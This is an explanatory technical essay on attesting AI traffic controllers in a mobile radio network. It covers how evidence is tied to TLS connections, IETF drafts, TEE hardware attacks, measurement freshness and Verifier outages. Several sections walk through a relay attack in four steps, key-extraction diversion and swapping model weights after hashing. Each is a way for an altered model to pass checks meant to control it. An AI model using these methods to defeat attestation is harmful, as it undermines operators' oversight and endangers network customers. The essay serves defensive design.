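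The researchers would need to define failure in advance. For slice-17, failure could mean that the slice missed its latency target during the 120 seconds, or that a neighbouring slice fell below its guaranteed capacity. Some misses would happen whatever the controller did. To separate these from the controller's failures, the enforcement point could withhold a random 5% of approved changes, on slices where that is safe, and the researchers could compare outcomes with and without the changes.

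The number of requests is manageable. To distinguish a live failure rate of 2% from a predicted 1%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a comparison of two equal groups needs roughly

n = 7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

requests in each group. One controller sends that many in just over three days. Requests from the same cell on the same evening are not independent, however, so the study should run for months and include holidays, equipment failures and large events. Hostile tickets and altered measurements belong in a replica of the network, where a successful attack would not affect customers.

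The most informative comparison would be between exact and inexact matches. If tests of version 5 predicted version 5's live failures much better than version 6's, checking for an exact digest match would be useful. If they predicted both about equally well, the operator could accept a supplier's routine updates with less testing. The logs would also record how often a controller's digest failed to match, which is the substitution rate used in the failure calculation.

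## Can the enforcement point rely on the evidence?

A log of matching digests is useful only if each digest describes the machine that sent the request. A bare digest is easy to copy, but even signed Evidence with a fresh nonce from the controller's server can mislead the radio node.

### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

Suppose an intruder installs an altered model on a rented server and uses a stolen credential to connect to the radio node as ai-ran-controller-7. The attack then takes four steps:

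1. The radio node sends a nonce and asks for Evidence.
2. The intruder's server forwards the nonce to a genuine server that runs traffic-optimizer-v5.
3. The genuine server's hardware signs the nonce together with the approved measurements.
4. The intruder's server passes this Evidence to the radio node and requests 40% more capacity.

In a relay attack, an intruder forwards the request for Evidence to a genuine server and presents the reply as its own. The signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the measurements match, but the Evidence describes a different machine. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because forwarding takes only a moment. The intruder doesn't have to break the genuine server's hardware, as long as that server answers requests for Evidence from strangers.

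Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, has written several analyses of such attacks. His *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (2026) distinguishes relay attacks from two related attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the radio node receives | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old Evidence from the same machine | A true report that is out of date | A nonce from outside the machine |
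| Diversion | The attestation key of any accepted machine | A false report with a valid signature | A hardware identifier in the Evidence |
| Relay | A genuine machine that answers requests, and the means to make its Evidence fit the connection | A true, recent report about another machine | A link to the connection or the request key |

The nonce must come from outside the server because a server that chooses its own can prepare Evidence in advance. It could sign a hundred reports on Monday, switch to version 4 on Tuesday and present those reports for the rest of the week. Sardar criticises the IETF's token standard for describing a nonce that the Attester generates itself, which gives no protection against replay.

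### Tying evidence to a connection or a key

The remedy for relay is to put a value in the Evidence that belongs to one connection only. Ritz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture*, set three conditions. The two ends must share a value specific to their session. Each end must derive its own "binder" from that value, so that nobody can substitute one end's binder for the other's. The signed Evidence must then include the binder. In a simple version,

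binder = H(session value || direction)

where the direction is "controller to radio node" or the reverse.

The relay attack uses two connections, one between the radio node and the intruder's server and one between the intruder's server and the genuine server. Each connection has its own session value. The genuine server signs the binder for its connection to the intruder, the radio node calculates a different binder for its own connection, and the comparison fails. This protection requires the genuine server to calculate the binder itself. If it signs any binder a caller supplies, the intruder can submit the one the radio node expects, and the comparison will succeed.

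That condition is awkward for xApps because the RIC, not the xApp, holds the connection to the radio node. In a similar arrangement, which Ritz and colleagues call a split deployment, software outside the TEE manages the connection and passes the binder in through an interface. They require that interface to be trusted. Otherwise, a compromised RIC could give an approved xApp's TEE the binder for a connection that carries someone else's requests.

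In the passport pattern, the Verifier must copy the binder into the Attestation Result. Otherwise, the radio node can confirm that some server passed, but not that this one did. But a result with a binder for one connection works only on that connection, so the controller can no longer present one result at many enforcement points, which was the pattern's main advantage.

For slice-17, it is probably better to have the controller sign each request with an attested key, as in the five-step arrangement described earlier. An intruder who relays the Attestation Result cannot sign a different request, and the controller can still use the same result at several radio nodes. The genuine controller must sign only requests that it computed. Otherwise, the intruder could send it a different request to sign.

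The key that authenticates the connection also has to belong to the measured environment. Ritz and colleagues describe an attack that presents a genuine environment's Evidence but uses a key generated elsewhere. The Verifier should therefore require evidence that the environment created the key and cannot export it.

### Attesting during or after the TLS handshake

If the evidence belongs to a connection, the parties must decide when to exchange it. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two ends agree on encryption keys and at least one end proves its identity. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) classifies designs by whether the hardware signs its claims before, during or after the handshake. Engineers' disagreements are mostly about the last two options.

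Attesting during the handshake has the advantage that the check finishes before any application data can flow. The controller's own code also needs no new messages, and the Evidence is as recent as the connection. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes a TLS extension for this.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, argue that the approach is unsafe. They modelled seven ways of tying Evidence to a handshake in ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol's logic for attacks, and found relay attacks on all seven. They grade each one by the strongest secret that it ties to the Evidence:

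| Secret tied to the Evidence | Designs that achieve it |
|---|---|
| Secret shared at the start of the handshake | Three of the seven, and the group's own proposal |
| Key that encrypts the handshake | Only the group's own proposal |
| Key that encrypts application data | None |

The last row matters most for slice-17, because the request for 12% is application data. TLS derives the key that protects this data from a record of the handshake that includes the server's Finished message. Evidence sent before that message cannot contain a value that depends on the key. The group's conclusion that linking the evidence to this key "may not be possible" without further assumptions is therefore plausible.

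The public vulnerability database lists the flaw as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues list products from Meta, Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys as vulnerable. Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems have published advisories, and Privasys stopped performing attestation during the handshake in September 2026. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without using formal methods and had not found the attack.

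The vendors' advisories are good evidence that the flaw is real, and a peer-reviewed conference has accepted the underlying paper. Some caution is still warranted because Sardar reported in the spring that every design failed even the weakest test, but three pass it in the September version. Sardar is also an author of a competing proposal to attest after the handshake. On the other side, three of the four people who wrote the architecture draft with the three conditions also wrote the handshake proposal.

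The proofs also cover only the case where the server attests and the client doesn't authenticate itself. If ai-ran-controller-7 opens the connection to the radio node, the controller is the client, and Sardar and colleagues make no claims about that arrangement. A similar weakness seems likely, but somebody would have to model that arrangement to confirm it.

Even with a secure handshake, evidence describes a machine only at the moment of signing. A controller may stay connected for weeks, and the supplier can replace version 5 with version 6 without dropping the connection. Sardar adds that some claims about an AI agent, including the weights of its trained model and its contextual data, may not be available during the handshake.

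Attesting after the handshake lets the radio node request attestation again over the same connection, but the software at each end must not act until the first check succeeds. The IETF's *SEAT* records a 2025 meeting of the IETF group that works on attested TLS, where participants raised the concern that an application might use the connection too early. One suggested solution is a thin software layer between TLS and the application that blocks all data until the check passes. In the slice-17 network, this layer would hold back the capacity request.

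Michael Richardson, a participant quoted by Sardar, stopped halfway through writing a protocol that attested devices only when they joined a network, because code that runs once tends to keep its bugs. He would use one protocol for both joining and later checks. Ritz and colleagues defend combining a first check during the handshake with later ones over the open connection. An operator who needs the later checks anyway has reason to ask what the first one adds, especially if it means maintaining two sets of code.

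### How long attestation takes

Markus Rudy, another participant, ran a preliminary test using Edgeless Systems' software, with both ends of the connection on the same machine. An ordinary TLS handshake took less than 2 milliseconds. Setting up the connection and generating Evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD's SEV-SNP and 1,020 milliseconds on Intel's TDX. Verifying the Intel Evidence took another 340 milliseconds, mostly spent waiting for remote services. Rudy expected local copies of the necessary certificates to reduce that time.

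The Intel total of 1.36 seconds is about 1% of slice-17's 120-second allocation, but it is as long as 136 loops of an xApp with a 10-millisecond loop. The test was small, and Rudy couldn't explain why Intel's figure was so high. Even if full attestation were ten times faster, though, it would still be too slow to run for every xApp request. A fast controller therefore has to attest beforehand and sign its requests with the attested key.

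Verifying evidence during the handshake also delays the connection. Sardar quotes Rudy as reporting massive drawbacks with that design, including timeouts in software that expected an ordinary handshake. But Yaroslav Rosomakho, speaking as an individual, warns that a pause after the connection opens could disrupt real-time applications more than a slow start would. A mobile network operator could avoid both problems by attesting a standby connection before the controller needs it.

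### The state of the IETF's work

The IETF formed the SEAT working group to settle these matters. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for one standard that ties attestation to TLS 1.3 or DTLS 1.3, the variant of TLS for messages that may arrive out of order. The standard may add extensions but may not change TLS's existing messages or how it derives keys. It must allow fresh evidence for each connection.

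By late September 2026, the IETF listed seven related drafts from individuals and one document that the group had adopted, which describes use cases and does not define a protocol. The group had not ruled out either approach at its November 2025 meeting, where an area director said that nothing was excluded yet. In March 2026, the chairs' slides at the IETF described the initial handshake proposal as out of scope, but its authors have since revised it several times. The debate was still at an early stage that month, when 7 participants had read the latest version of the handshake draft and 19 had not, according to the minutes in the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*.

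An operator buying equipment now would therefore get a supplier's own protocol, and should ask which key or connection that protocol ties its Evidence to. The eventual standard may also not cover some radio links. For example, the charter mentions IKEv2, the key-exchange protocol for E2 traffic protected with IPsec, only as possible future work.

### Stolen hardware keys

Binding stops relay attacks only while the hardware's signing key stays secret. An attacker who extracts that key can sign approved measurements, the correct nonce and the correct binder on a machine running any model, which Sardar calls diversion.

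TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM, all from 2025, are physical attacks on the connection between a processor and its memory. Sardar cites TEE.fail and WireTap, along with the slightly earlier BadRAM, as practical demonstrations of diversion. Sardar and colleagues compare the public records of several attacks on TEEs:

| Attack | Vendor response or public record | Severity (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
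| WireTap | Announcements from Intel and AMD, no CVE | None assigned |
| TEE.fail | No CVE | None assigned |
| BadRAM | AMD security bulletin | 5.3 |
| Staleus | One CVE | 4.0 |
| BreakFAST | Two CVEs | 4.2 and 5.9 |
| Fabricked | One CVE | 5.9 |

Sardar and colleagues use these scores to argue that attested TLS, at 7.5, is one of the weakest links in this technology. The comparison is of limited use to a network operator. A missing score may only mean that the chip maker doesn't claim to protect against physical attacks, so it can't be read as zero. The scoring system also gives lower scores to attacks that need physical access, on the assumption that such access is hard to get, which may be fair for a guarded data centre but not for a roadside cabinet.

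### Radio sites and data centres

Guards at the operator's data centre offer less protection if the Verifier accepts Evidence from any genuine processor. An attacker can buy a server of the same type, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate ai-ran-controller-7 without going near the data centre.

The operator can prevent this attack by listing the individual machines that may run its controllers. The Evidence must then contain a hardware identifier, and the Verifier must reject Evidence from any machine not on the list, even if the signature is valid. An attacker then has to reach one of the listed machines, so their location matters.

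Slow rApps can run in a few guarded buildings. Fast control has to run nearer the antennas, because distance adds delay, and some of those sites have no staff. The controllers with the least time for checks may therefore run where intruders can spend the longest alone with the hardware. The risk also grows with the number of sites. An operator with 20,000 sites should expect 20 intrusions a year if intruders get into 0.1% of them annually.

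At some of these sites, attesting the controller doesn't help, because an intruder who controls the radio node itself can make it skip the check or change the slice's share directly. The operator should aim to keep that damage local by ensuring that a controller's key at one site authorises changes only to that site's cells.

An operator may place Verifiers at radio sites to save time. If they all share one signing key, an intruder who steals it can approve any controller in the network. Separate keys would limit the damage to one site and let the operator revoke only the stolen key.

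### Hashing once and protecting the copy

Evidence can also be genuine, correctly tied to its connection and still too old. A model with 8 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each takes up 16 GB. At an assumed hashing speed of 2 GB per second, a digest of its weights takes

16 GB / 2 GB per second = 8 seconds

A digest that takes 8 seconds to compute would hold up 800 loops of a 10-millisecond xApp, or 8 loops of one that runs once a second. Hashing even a 20 MB optimiser would take 10 milliseconds, the whole of the fastest loop. The server therefore has to compute the digest when it loads the model and reuse it for later requests.

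The reused digest remains accurate only if nobody can change the weights after the server hashes them. If the server hashes a file on disk and then reopens it to load the weights, an intruder can replace the file in between. To prevent this, the measuring component should copy the weights into protected memory, hash that copy and run the model from it.

After the model is measured, several protections must hold at once. The TEE must keep the operating system and other programs from altering its memory. The controller's own code should be able to read the weights but not write to them, since a flaw in that code would otherwise let an intruder edit the model from inside the TEE. If the server sends the weights to a GPU, the GPU's memory and the link to it need equivalent protection. The server should also reject any command to load another model unless it records a new measurement. These rules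 belong in the measured software, where a Verifier can check them before accepting an old digest.

*Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026) allows a Verifier to use a new nonce as a signal for the server to discard its stored claims and collect them again. Without this signal, the server may sign an old digest with the new nonce, so the Evidence should give the time of the measurement as well as proof of when the server signed it.

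The same draft allows a Verifier to request selected claims, so it could check the small items often and the weights rarely. A 1 MB settings file takes half a millisecond to hash at 2 GB per second, so a server can easily measure it again every minute. Hashing 16 GB of weights once an hour in the background would take 0.2% of each hour and could reveal a failure in the memory protections.

### How long a result may last

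The age of the underlying facts has an upper limit:

maximum age = time between measurements + lifetime of the result + lifetime of the permit

If the server measures its weights once a day, an Attestation Result lasts ten minutes, and a permit lasts four seconds, the radio node may act on a measurement up to 24 hours, 10 minutes and 4 seconds old. Cutting the result's lifetime to one minute hardly changes this maximum age. It mainly helps the operator withdraw approval quickly after learning of a problem.

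The right lifetime for a result depends on how often the controller makes requests. At one request every two minutes, a substitute model could send about five requests before a ten-minute result expired. An xApp with a 10-millisecond loop could make 60,000 decisions in the same period. Limiting it to five would require the result to expire after 50 milliseconds, which is less time than the faster processor in Rudy's test needed to produce new Evidence. No practical lifetime is short enough for such an xApp, so the operator has to rely on the protections that keep the model from changing and on limits to what the xApp may do.

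Shorter result lifetimes also increase the Verifier's workload. With 5,000 controllers and results that last ten minutes, it appraises about 8 pieces of Evidence a second. At Rudy's 340 milliseconds each, about three appraisals are running at any time. Results that last one minute would raise that to 28.

Checks triggered by events can catch changes that a timer would miss. The operator should require new Evidence after any of these:

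- a restart, or a move to another machine
- a new model, prompt, configuration or version of the inference code
- resumption of an old connection, because Ritz and colleagues warn that earlier evidence may no longer describe the machine
- a change of the keys that protect the connection
- withdrawal of an approved measurement, or a newly published hardware flaw
- an alarm from a monitor, or signs of a break-in at the site.

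A compromised server may fail to report its own changes. Birkholz and colleagues describe a streaming arrangement in which the server keeps sending Evidence to a subscribed Verifier. If the Verifier treats a missed report as a failure, an intruder cannot hide a change by stopping the reports. A faulty cable can also interrupt them and would look the same as an attack, so the operator needs a policy that covers both.

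### When the Verifier is unavailable

A Verifier that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Two independent Verifiers with the same record would be down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year, though a shared power supply or a bad software update could stop both. If stored results last ten minutes and controllers renew them after five, an outage of less than five minutes stops no requests.

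The radio node needs different rules for missing evidence and bad evidence. A measurement that conflicts with the approved list is a reason to refuse the controller at once. A Verifier that doesn't answer gives no information about the controller. Error messages should therefore distinguish the two. Ritz and colleagues recommend only that the application be able to tell when a handshake failed because of attestation, which could mean either case. For a controller already connected, they expect a failed check to lead to reduced access or a closed connection, but leave the choice to policy.

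| Response to an outage | What the network keeps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every request | Protection from unapproved controllers | Optimisation stops, and earlier changes may remain in force |
| Return to a safe configuration | Protection, and a tested minimum service | Lower performance, and work to keep the configuration current |
| Extend old results | Normal optimisation | A substituted model may keep control |

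Refusing every request when the Verifier fails is mostly safe for slice-17, because the radio nodes can carry traffic without the RIC and the slice returns to its normal share when the extra 12% ends after 120 seconds. Other changes do not end by themselves. If an energy-saving rApp switched off part of an antenna overnight and the Verifier failed at 06:00, a strict rule would refuse the request to switch it on again, leaving morning customers with only the network's overnight capacity.

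A safe configuration avoids this, because the radio node applies it without asking a controller. It might restore all antennas, give each slice its guaranteed minimum and reserve capacity for emergency calls. Engineers have to write and test it for each type of site and revise it when customers' contracts change. Switching thousands of cells at once could itself disturb service, so the operator should stagger the change where it can.

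Extending old results is tempting during a busy evening. A simple calculation shows when it makes sense. Let q be the chance that a request comes from a substituted model, B the benefit of a good change and C the cost of a bad one, and treat every change from the approved model as good. Accepting the request is worthwhile on average only if

q < B / (B + C)

If the harm from a bad change is 50 times the benefit of a good one, q must be below about 2%. It may well be that low in a random outage. But an intruder could also cause the outage by flooding the Verifier with traffic, and then q is much higher for the requests that the node is about to accept. The radio node usually cannot distinguish between the two kinds of outage.

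A controller should never gain powers when attestation fails. If the network must stay up, it is probably best to let stored results expire normally and then return to the safe configuration. During the outage, the radio node could still accept a few requests that move the network towards that configuration, such as releasing extra capacity or switching an antenna back on, because these do little harm whichever model sends them.
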